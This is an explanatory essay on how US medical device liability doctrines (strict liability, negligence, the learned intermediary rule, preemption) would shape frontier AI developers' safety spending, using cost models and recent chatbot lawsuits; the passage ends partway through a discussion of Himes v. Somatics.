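# Medical device liability law and the safety incentives of frontier AI developers

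## How can liability law change what a developer spends on safety?

In American law, medical device liability determines when the maker of a device, such as a pacemaker or an artificial hip, must pay a patient injured by it. Much of this law concerns three questions: whether the maker pays for any injury from a defective product (strict liability) or only for injuries it carelessly caused (negligence); whether a maker that has warned the doctor must also warn the patient (the learned intermediary doctrine); and whether federal approval of a device blocks injury claims under state law (preemption). The answers affect how much makers, doctors, hospitals and patients each pay for injuries. They also change a maker's financial incentive to prevent injuries, an effect that matters for artificial intelligence.

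Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals now use these models at work, but American law has few rules specific to these models. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls regulation before release "anemic" and expects ordinary injury law to govern the field until that changes.

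### Torts and defects

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money, called damages, usually under US state law. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. She does not need a contract with the defendant. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. So a patient can sue the maker of a device that the hospital bought, and someone can at least try to sue the developer of a model she has never used.

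For product cases, courts often look to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, which divides product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a pacemaker with a cracked seal, and it counts as a defect even if the maker took all possible care. A design defect is a fault in the intended design, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings. In most design cases, the plaintiff must show that a safer, reasonable alternative design was available at the time of sale. A law-journal commentary, also titled *Restatement Third, Torts*, calls this requirement by far the most controversial in the Restatement. An injury alone does not prove a defect. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, gives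 the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone knew, was working properly.

Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI, because every customer of a given model gets the same model. Most failures will look like design problems (how the developer trained the model, which safeguards it added) or warning problems. Whether a model is a "product" is less settled. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. If that holds for AI models, the plaintiff has to sue for ordinary negligence and show what the developer did wrong. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, prefers product liability law because it focuses the court on the defect in the product rather than on the developer's often opaque practices.

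Courts are now considering the first large batch of such suits. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT wrote the schedule she followed to taper off the medication keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The same month Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company over a 15-year-old's death and harms to mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a different kind of suit, over a user's harm to other people. It alleges that the chatbot encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

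### From developer to patient

The woman with epilepsy allegedly took her schedule directly from the chatbot. In a hospital, more parties are involved. A frontier developer trains a model, a software company builds an app on it that drafts treatment plans, and a hospital installs the app. The software company and the hospital are both deployers, businesses or institutions that put the model to use. A doctor reads the draft and prescribes. The doctor is a professional intermediary, a licensed person who stands between the product and the person it may harm. The chain is much the same with a law firm, a lawyer and a client.

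An injured patient could sue the doctor for malpractice, the hospital as the doctor's employer or for choosing its tools carelessly, the app company, and the developer. How courts divide the damages among them affects which of them try to prevent future injuries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard result from the economics of accidents that when several parties could each reduce the harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to take too little care. It criticizes current law because the human who approves the last step can face a claim while the designer of the component that caused the error does not.

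Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, argues that the developer is often the party that can prevent harm most cheaply, because it controls the design, the training data and the safety protocols, while users have little expertise and less control. This argument is persuasive for a consumer using a chatbot, but weaker for a hospital, which knows its own patients and can decide where not to use the app.

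Medical devices are a natural comparison for AI models because they reach people through a similar chain. A surgeon chooses the device for the patient, but the maker of such a complex product knows far more about how it fails than the surgeon does, let alone the patient. Courts have spent decades deciding who pays when these devices fail. The comparison is imperfect because a general-purpose model, unlike a pacemaker, has no fixed set of uses.

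### What counts as safety spending

For a model developer, safety spending means money, staff time or forgone sales that go into making harm less likely. It covers:

- testing before release, from checks on drug-dosing answers to evaluations for dangerous capabilities;
- changes to training, such as collecting examples that teach the model to refuse to give unqualified advice;
- safeguards around the model, such as filters that block certain requests;
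- warnings to deployers, professionals and users about what the model does badly;
- monitoring after release, and repairing what the monitoring turns up;
- delaying a release, or withholding it.

The last item, delaying a release, involves no direct payment, but it can easily cost the most. A developer that holds a model back for three months gives up three months of revenue from it.

### The cost model

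The standard model of liability and care comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) lets x stand for what the injurer spends on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h for the harm. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected cost of accidents. Spending more than this would usually prevent more accidents, but would raise the total cost. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident does harm of 100. Spending 3 on care cuts its probability from 15% to 10%, so the total cost falls from 15 to 13. Spending 6 cuts the probability only to 8%, which raises the total to 14. An injurer who pays for all the harm spends 3, because its costs are then the same as society's, while one who pays for none of the harm spends nothing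 on care.

Real developers sit somewhere between. Let s be the liability share, the fraction of the expected harm from its product that a developer expects to pay for, and write H for the harm. The developer then picks x to minimise

x + s·p(x)·H.

Suppose a medical model could cause harm of $100 million, and the developer has three options.

| Safety spending | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Developer's total at s = 1 | Developer's total at s = 0.4 |
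|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| $2 million | 6% | $6 million | $8 million | $4.4 million |
| $5 million | 4% | $4 million | $9 million | $6.6 million |

Spending $2 million on safety removes $4 million of expected harm, but the developer saves only s × $4 million, so the spending pays for itself only if s is above 0.5. The developer therefore spends the $2 million at s = 1 and nothing at s = 0.4. Skipping the spending at s = 0.4 saves the developer $0.4 million but raises total costs to society from $8 million to $10 million.

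With the same numbers, a fall in s from 1 to 0.6 changes nothing, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 eliminates the whole safety budget. The change is this abrupt because the developer has only three options. If it can vary x smoothly, it keeps spending until the last dollar reduces expected liability by exactly one dollar (in symbols, until −p′(x)·s·H = 1), and with the usual diminishing returns, every cut in s reduces the budget a little. Real spending is probably a mixture of the two, since a company can buy a few more tests but must either delay a launch or not.

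A lower s can also lead the developer to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Suppose the model would bring in $5 million of profit before any of these costs. At s = 1, the cheapest plan costs $8 million, so the developer should hold the model back. At s = 0.4, the cheapest plan costs $4 million, so the developer releases the model and spends nothing on safety.

This analysis assumes that the developer knows p(x) and cares only about averages. Nobody knows p(x) this precisely for a new frontier model, so the exact threshold does not hold, although the direction of the effect does.

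### What moves the liability share

Ordinary assumptions can produce a share of 0.4. If half of the injured patients sue, and courts put 80% of the loss on the developer and the rest on the doctor, then s is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Many patients will never learn that a model played a part in their treatment, and those who do must trace the injury through the doctor, the app and the model. Shavell's remedy for injurers who often escape suit is to raise damages in proportion. If only 40% of the harm leads to payment, damages of two and a half times the harm bring s back to 1.

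The plaintiff's own mistakes can also lower the developer's share of the damages. By Haykel's count, four states and the District of Columbia bar a plaintiff who was even 1% at fault from recovering anything. Twelve states reduce her damages in proportion to her fault, and another 33 do so up to a cut-off, at or just above half the fault, beyond which she gets nothing. These rules most affect people who use a model directly, since they are more likely to have contributed to the error than, for example, a patient under anaesthetic.

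A developer also can't pay more than it has, so very large harms lower s however strict the rule. This hardly matters for the $100 million accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a sudden liability of $20 billion and found that Alphabet or Microsoft could bear it, while several of the younger AI companies plausibly could not, given their 2025 finances. Insurance preserves the developer's incentive to take precautions if the premium depends on those precautions, and weakens it otherwise.

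A developer can also spend money to change s, which has been fixed so far. Say that a $0.5 million programme of warnings to doctors shifts most of the blame onto them and lowers s from 1 to 0.4, without making anyone safer. The developer's total is then $0.5 million plus $4 million, or $4.5 million, which is less than the $8 million it would pay with better testing and no warnings. Once it has the warnings, it no longer has reason to pay for the testing. Warnings that doctors heed would also lower p and so prevent some injuries. But a developer that looks only at its own total has no reason to prefer spending that prevents injuries over spending that only shifts liability, if both save it the same amount.

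The device doctrines work through these two channels. Under negligence, s drops to zero for a developer that can prove reasonable care, so the precautions worth paying for are those a court can see. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a developer benefits from warning the professional but gets little credit for telling the patient. Preemption can bring s close to zero for whole classes of claims, which gives the developer a reason to spend money on getting approval.

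Testing lowers p when the developer acts on the results, but those results may also be used as evidence against the developer in court. Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious flaw in relying on liability alone, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, and the threat of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and from disclosing what they learn.

### Other reasons to spend

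Developers would spend something on safety even if nobody could sue them, because accidents lose them customers. Suppose the medical accident would also lose the developer $20 million in cancelled contracts. At s = 0.4 its totals become $6 million, $5.6 million and $7.4 million, so it now spends the $2 million. The threshold for s drops from 0.5 to 0.3. A legal rule that sharply reduces safety spending by a developer with no reputation to lose may therefore have no effect on spending by a well-known one.

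Shavell argues that if customers fully understood a product's risks, they would pay less for a dangerous one, and its maker would take the right amount of care without any liability. Hospitals don't have that knowledge about AI models, and the patient is usually not the customer. Trout adds, from a review of the economic literature, that reputation disciplines firms less as competition increases. Trout also argues that each developer has too little reason to prevent a disaster, because some of the damage to reputation would fall on other developers. Developers also have too little reason to do safety research, since rivals can use the results without paying for them.

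Deployers who fear being sued may demand a safer model and pay more for it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which the companies that use an AI model bear all the direct costs of accidents, and the developer negotiates an access fee with each company. The developer still invests in safety because a safer model earns higher fees. It may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole, because the fees don't capture all the value its safety work creates. The analysis covers everyday errors such as bad advice and explicitly excludes catastrophes. For everyday errors, freeing the developer from liability would weaken its incentive to invest in safety but not remove it.

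A regulator can require tests before anyone gets hurt, and regulation doesn't depend on a victim finding a lawyer or on the developer having enough money to pay. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), regulation's weakness is that the regulator doesn't know enough about the risk to set the right standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues would prefer to have both regulation and tort law for frontier AI, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one. Breaking a safety rule also raises a developer's liability share, because courts treat the breach as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance normally helps less, because a developer that followed every rule can still lose in court unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

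## Does strict liability push developers harder than negligence?

A developer pays more in damages under strict liability than under negligence, but it doesn't necessarily spend more on safety. Under the pure strict liability that economists study, a developer pays for every accident its product causes, whether or not the product was defective. Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* that both rules lead to the same level of care if courts make no mistakes, which the economist John Prather Brown first proved in 1973.

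If the developer of the medical model expects to pay for all the harm it is liable for (s = 1), it spends $2 million on testing under strict liability, as before. Under negligence, a court that knows the same numbers treats spending that $2 million as reasonable care. A developer that skips the testing then faces $10 million in expected damages, while one that does the testing faces none. The developer therefore tests under both rules, but the remaining $6 million of expected harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on patients under negligence.

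### What negligence leaves out

Strict liability and negligence create the same incentives only for precautions that a court can observe and judge. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that the two rules have different effects on how much of a risky activity people do. A careful driver pays nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives the driver no reason to skip a pointless trip. Under strict liability, every trip adds to the damages the driver can expect to pay.

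A developer's equivalent choice is how widely to deploy a model. If 60 hospitals use the medical model, the remaining $6 million of expected harm comes to $100,000 at each. Suppose another hospital would pay $50,000 more than the developer would spend to supply it. Under negligence the developer makes the sale, although it adds $100,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer has to add that $100,000 to the price, and the hospital declines. Shavell's partial remedy under negligence is for courts to require somewhat more care than its cost would otherwise justify, which makes the activity less attractive.

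The size of this problem depends on what buyers know. In Shavell's analysis, restaurant customers who know the risk of food poisoning weigh it along with the price of a meal, so they buy the right number of meals even under negligence. A hospital that expects malpractice claims will likewise weigh some of the risk to its patients, but it will give that risk too little weight if it underestimates how often the model fails.

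Strict liability can also lead to overuse. In Shavell's example, a power lawn mower owner who can recover for every injury has no reason to mow less often. Likewise, a hospital that pays a flat annual fee and bears none of the losses has little reason to avoid using the model on cases it handles badly. Charging for each query would reduce this problem, because the fee could include the expected harm from that query.

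Negligence also doesn't reward precautions that courts can't see. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. A court may find an AI developer's records of a safety test but be unable to tell how hard anyone thought about the results.

For frontier AI, the most important difference between strict liability and negligence is probably their effect on safety research. Suppose that after the $2 million of testing, a further $1 million of research into safer training methods would cut expected harm from $6 million to $4.5 million. A strictly liable developer would pay for the research because it saves $1.5 million in expected damages. Under negligence, if no court would require the research, the developer owes nothing after the testing and would lose $1 million by doing more. Shavell drew this conclusion about safety research in general in 1980. It applies especially to frontier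 AI because nobody yet has a reliable method for making models safe, so following the best current practice still leaves a lot of risk.

Courts also make mistakes, and negligence requires them to decide more than strict liability does. Besides establishing the harm and its cause, a court must work out how much care was worth taking and how much the developer took. If there is a 20% chance that a court will wrongly find the $2 million of testing inadequate, the developer still faces $1.2 million in expected damages. It would therefore spend $0.5 million on paperwork that cuts the chance to 5%, since this saves $0.9 million, even if the paperwork protects no patient. The $1 million of research would still not pay for itself, unless it also helped persuade the court that the developer had taken enough care.

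### When the developer pays for only part of the harm

So far strict liability looks better for safety, but this assumes that the developer expects to pay for the whole loss. The comparison changes when the developer expects to pay only 40% of it (s = 0.4), as in the earlier case where half the patients sued and the doctor bore a fifth of the loss.

| Safety spending | Expected harm | Developer's total, strict, s = 1 | Negligence, s = 1 | Strict, s = 0.4 | Negligence, s = 0.4 |
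|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| $2 million on testing | $6 million | $8 million | $2 million | $4.4 million | $2 million |
| $3 million on testing and research | $4.5 million | $7.5 million | $3 million | $4.8 million | $3 million |

At s = 1, the developer spends $3 million under strict liability and $2 million under negligence. At s = 0.4, it spends nothing under strict liability but still spends $2 million under negligence. Under negligence, testing removes all of the developer's liability, including liability for accidents that testing doesn't prevent, so it pays for itself whenever s is above 0.2. Under strict liability, testing pays for itself only when s is above 0.5, and research only when s is above two-thirds.

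Strict liability pushes a developer harder than negligence only if the developer expects to pay for most of the harm it causes. If many victims never sue, or the developer couldn't pay a large judgment, negligence can create a stronger incentive to take ordinary precautions, but it still creates no incentive to do the research.

Negligence could lose this advantage in two ways. First, courts could set the standard too high. If they required the $5 million option from the original example, a developer at s = 0.4 would rather spend nothing and risk $4 million in damages. Second, courts could limit damages to the harm that testing would have prevented. The table assumes that a careless developer pays for all the harm, including accidents that testing would not have prevented. Shavell makes the same assumption, because courts often can't tell which accidents those were. If courts could tell,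 and charged only for the $4 million of preventable harm, the threshold under negligence would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the same as under strict liability.

### How strict is strict liability for devices?

Courts do not apply the economists' pure rule to products. The main source of American strict product liability is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1965. It makes a commercial seller liable for harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user", even if the seller took all possible care, but the plaintiff still has to prove the defect. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call the label "strict" misleading for this reason. They cite a large literature that finds little difference between defect and fault in design and warning cases.

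Makers of drugs and devices get further protection from comment k to section 402A, which covers "unavoidably unsafe" products. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could do serious damage but treated a fatal disease. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. The comment was written mainly for drugs, but many courts later applied it to implants.

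States disagree about how far this protection goes:

- California exempts all prescription drugs from strict liability for design. Its Supreme Court did so in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), partly out of concern that liability would delay new drugs and raise their prices. A California appeals court extended the exemption to implanted devices in *Hufft v. Horowitz* (1992). Patients there can still sue over manufacturing flaws, poor warnings and negligence.
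- Utah requires more from some device makers. In *Burningham v. Wright Medical* (2019), a case about hip implants, its Supreme Court declined to exempt every device with 510(k) clearance, the lighter federal review. The maker has to show that its own device was unavoidably unsafe.
- Nebraska also decides product by product, since *Freeman v. Hoffman-La Roche* (2000), a case about an acne drug.

For ordinary products, the *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 usually requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, which makes the similarity to negligence plainer. To decide whether the plaintiff has shown one, a court weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, as it does under negligence.

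This test also leaves the same gap for research. A patient hurt by an untested medical model can point to the tested version as the safer alternative, but she will struggle to point to one that would have required another $1 million of research, unless an expert can show that the method was already feasible.

Section 6(c) of the *Restatement (Third)* is much more favorable to makers of prescription drugs and devices. It treats a device's design as defective only if well-informed health-care providers would not prescribe the device to any class of patients. An implant that is worse than its rival for nearly everyone passes if it is the right choice for some small group. Design liability then gives the maker little reason to improve the implant for everyone else. The Nebraska court rejected section 6(c) in *Freeman*. If courts applied a similar rule to general-purpose models, design claims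 would almost disappear, because such a model is nearly always useful to someone.

Strict liability is still stricter than negligence in some ways. Good quality control is no defence to a manufacturing defect claim, and in a design case the plaintiff can focus on the device itself.

### What would count as a defect in a trained model?

Some AI failures would be manufacturing defects in the ordinary sense. A hospital might receive a corrupted copy of a model, or the developer's servers might run the model without a safety filter that the design included.

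The "intended design" of a trained model is less clear. Its answers result from training on large amounts of data and aren't written by engineers. If the design is the training procedure, a model that recommends a lethal dose may have come out as designed. If the design is the behaviour the developer was aiming for, the same answer departs from the design and is a manufacturing defect, and most failures of frontier models would then fall under true strict liability. Courts would probably resist the second reading, because it would turn almost every complaint about design into a manufacturing claim.

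In *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, Duffourc and Gerke (2024) expect many injuries to go uncompensated, for a related reason. When a system was working as designed and nobody can explain why it produced a harmful output, a patient may be unable to connect her injury to anything a responsible party did wrong.

In a design claim, the patient must identify a safer alternative design, such as an extra filter, more training on drug doses, or a model that refuses dosing questions. Refusal would prevent some injuries, but it would also withhold correct answers from other patients, and a court would have to weigh that loss against the injuries prevented. To be fair, the court should compare whole designs rather than compare the harmful answer with the one the model should have given.

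Software is easier to test for evidence than an implant, because an expert can feed the same patient record to two versions of a model thousands of times, while nobody can repeat a hip operation with a different implant. The expert needs the conversation logs, the exact version the hospital used and its settings. The developer or the app company controls most of these, so a patient will normally need a court order to get them.

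The results may still not help the patient. In the worked example, testing cuts the probability of an accident from 10% to 6%, so it would prevent four in ten accidents. Courts traditionally require the plaintiff to show that the defendant's failure more likely than not caused the injury. If the evidence can't distinguish the preventable accidents from the others, the probability that the failure to test caused any given injury is only 40%, and every patient loses. A developer that knows this has no legal reason to test, under either negligence or a design claim.

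Shavell describes an alternative that some courts have used, in which the defendant pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. Under this rule, the developer would pay 40% of $10 million, or $4 million, and the $2 million of testing would again be worth its cost.

The alternative-design test is also limited to foreseeable risks. Tschider (2021), in *Medical Device Artificial Intelligence*, argues that predicting every hazard AI algorithms pose to patients is nearly impossible because the algorithms are opaque and can change. A developer may therefore escape a design claim if a failure was unforeseeable, although a pure strict liability rule would make it pay.

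Some states, including California, also let a plaintiff argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proposing an alternative design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, make this argument against OpenAI. But Goldberg and Zipursky note that since 1994 California has required a comparison of risks and benefits whenever the jury needs experts to judge the defect. A jury may feel able to decide without experts how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager, but is unlikely to feel able to judge a cancer drug dose without them.

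### *Garcia* and the cases after it

All of these product claims depend on an AI system being a product. The first prominent ruling on that question came on May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. The company argued that strict product liability didn't apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

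Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, let the product claims proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to her order as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

This distinction could affect which safety measures developers adopt. A missing age check, or a character that presents itself as a real person, is fairly easy to describe as a defect in the app. A wrong drug dose is part of what the model wrote, so a developer could argue that it counts as ideas and expressions. If courts accepted this argument, product liability would encourage developers to improve the features around a model more than the accuracy of its answers, which is usually what matters for medical and legal uses.

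Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Lena Kempe, an attorney writing in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), calls it a "complete game-changer" and advises AI companies to test their systems as product manufacturers do. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question of whether AI is a product as still open. This more cautious reading is safer, because a trial judge made the ruling at an early stage, taking the mother's allegations as true, and the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The court denied a request for an early appeal in July 2025, as the National Law Review notes, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

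Later cases have not settled the matter. In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court was unwilling to extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A developer can therefore still face a large verdict for negligence even if the law doesn't treat its system as a product.

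In May 2026 Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026).

The main test is likely to come in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI now proceed together. The Raine family's suit is among those covered by the Superior Court's coordination order of February 3, 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related suit, which alleges that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

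Eight state attorneys general took a different approach on October 14, 2026, when they filed separate suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and they cite dangerous medical advice as one example of harm. A court can decide such a claim without calling a model a product or finding that a safer design was possible. This kind of claim pushes a developer to make its marketing match its testing, which it can do by testing more or promising less.

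### Changing the rule by statute

Legislatures can decide directly whether AI systems count as products. US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, and products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

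Despite the product liability label, the bill's design claim depends on whether the developer used reasonable care. The bill would therefore do more to make suits possible than to make liability strict. That could still matter a great deal if it raised a developer's liability share from almost nothing to above 0.2, the point at which testing saves the developer as much as it costs under negligence in the example.

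The European Union has gone further by expressly counting software, including AI systems, as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

Under the new directive, an injured person must show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused her harm, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. This addresses the problem that Duffourc and Gerke describe, and it should raise the liability share for opaque models.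 The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

The European rule is still not pure strict liability, because in most cases a developer can avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence. The test is what anyone could have known rather than what the developer knew, so a developer can't protect itself by not looking for defects. But under this defence it also doesn't pay for dangers that only new research would have revealed, so it has less reason to do that research.

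The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses. A patient injured by a wrong dose could claim under it, but a client who loses money because a lawyer relied on a model's bad advice could not.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, question whether makers of widely sold products should face product liability at all. They argue that lawsuits may add little to safety because customers avoid products with a bad safety record and regulators already set safety standards. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

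Their evidence comes mainly from three industries:

- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly in those years than it had before.
- For cars, a statistical study covering 1950 to 1988 found essentially no effect of liability on deaths. Its author also examined five safety problems in detail and concluded that liability had not been necessary for any of the improvements, though it may have hastened some.
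- Suits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that a few weak studies can't justify abolishing a body of law. Two earlier reviews of much the same research had reached no firm conclusion. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, because largely the same technology keeps a plane in the air and keeps it safe, and human biology limits how far a maker can redesign a vaccine. In a 1983 interview study, executives of large firms reported that liability influenced their design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, though they often found it unclear what the law required of them.

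Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits, which often uncover the facts that alarm customers and regulators. Even if liability and regulation duplicate each other, that alone doesn't show which should go. Finally, they argue on moral grounds that someone whose toaster catches fire because the maker ignored an obvious risk should be able to hold the maker to account. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out of their analysis.

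The reply shows that the evidence is too thin to justify abolition, but it doesn't remove the problem of legal costs, which Goldberg and Zipursky partly concede. In the worked example, strict liability leads to the extra research and lowers the total of safety spending and expected harm by $0.5 million, from $8 million to $7.5 million. But the developer also pays $4.5 million in expected damages. If each dollar of damages came with a dollar of legal expenses, the legal bill would be nine times the gain. Under negligence, a developer that clearly met the standard would in theory face no suits. Real cases are rarely so clear, and Shavell finds no general answer to which rule costs more to run, because strict liability should produce more claims but each negligence claim should cost more.

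Liability also risks discouraging useful products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts may treat new kinds of risk more harshly than familiar ones, even when the new product is safer overall. A diagnostic model could reduce total errors but make some mistakes that no doctor would make, and those mistakes would look terrible to a jury.

Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions behind Polinsky and Shavell's doubts. The leading models are widely sold and get a lot of press attention, which should strengthen market pressure. But they face little regulation before release, and buyers can't easily compare how often two models give dangerous advice. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that liability is more useful when the victims are strangers to the company, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers can't punish the company by taking their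 business elsewhere. A hospital patient is in much the same position, since she usually has no say in which model her doctor consults.

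## When does warning the doctor protect the device maker?

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker of prescription drugs or devices usually meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor. A patient who never heard about the risk then has no failure-to-warn claim against the maker. The doctrine protects the maker only if the warning is adequate and goes to someone who can act on it, and most of the litigation is about these two conditions.

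### The arthritis drug that gave the doctrine its name

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967, though later courts usually date it to 1966), an Eighth Circuit case that the drug maker lost. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, an arthritis drug, every day for about four years. The drug destroys part of the retina in a small percentage of patients, and it permanently damaged her sight.

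The first medical article on the problem appeared in October 1959, almost a year after Cornish started taking the drug. In 1960 Sterling added the risk to its product card, an information sheet that its sales staff gave to doctors, but the jury heard that doctors did not regularly consult these cards. Sterling did not write to every doctor about the risk until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. She won $80,000.

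Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would have. Some courts had accepted this argument for products sold over the counter, partly because a label is useless to a shopper who doesn't know she is allergic. The Eighth Circuit replied that Cornish had a doctor, and that a doctor who knew the symptoms had an excellent chance of preventing the injury. So the doctor's role was originally a reason to require a warning.

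The other half of the doctrine, that warning the doctor is enough, is older. In *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl*, Chief Justice Davis (2007) traces it to a 1948 New York case about a child who died after receiving more than the recommended dose of a prescription suppository.

### What the maker must tell the doctor

Justice Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, set out the rule for a unanimous California Supreme Court. It works in four steps:

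1. The maker must warn doctors of any risk that is more than negligible and that the medical community doesn't generally know about. It can leave out risks that are speculative, remote or already familiar to doctors.
2. Once the maker has done this, it owes the patient no separate warning. The doctor must now tell her what she needs to know to make an informed choice.
3. If the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient can sue the doctor but not the maker.
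4. If the maker failed to warn the doctor adequately, the patient can sue the maker.

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that a reasonably careful maker would have known about the risk and warned of it. Under strict liability, she has to show only that the risk was known or could have been discovered using the best science of the time. Under either standard, a maker can't defend itself by saying it hadn't kept up with the science.

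The doctrine has three premises: the doctor understands technical information about risks better than the patient does, exercises independent judgment in weighing the risks for that particular patient, and can pass on the warning and explain it. Groban adds that a patient who received the technical warning directly from the maker might refuse life-saving treatment.

Section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third)* also covers cases where these premises fail. A maker must give reasonable warnings to the doctors and other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If it knows or has reason to know that they won't be able to reduce the risk, it must warn the patient directly.

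Warning the doctor directly protects the maker only against claims that its warnings were inadequate. If a pacemaker has a cracked seal, the maker is liable however well it briefed the surgeon, and a patient can still argue that a safer design was available. Justice O'Hern (1999), in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*, repeats New Jersey's earlier refusal to give makers of prescription drugs "blanket immunity" from design and manufacturing claims. Warnings affect design claims indirectly, since comment k protects only makers that warn adequately.

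### What the patient must prove

The patient has to show both that the warning was inadequate and that a better one would have changed what happened. The second is difficult to show when the doctor stands by the treatment.

Michelle Himes had severe depression, and at least nine drugs had failed to help. Her doctor, Raymond Fidaleo, gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She said she had been warned only of short-term memory loss. She also said that Somatics, which made the machine, had not told Fidaleo that the treatment could cause permanent amnesia and brain damage. Fidaleo testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. A federal trial court ruled for Somatics on that basis, and the appeals court asked California's Supreme Court whether the doctor's decision was all that mattered.

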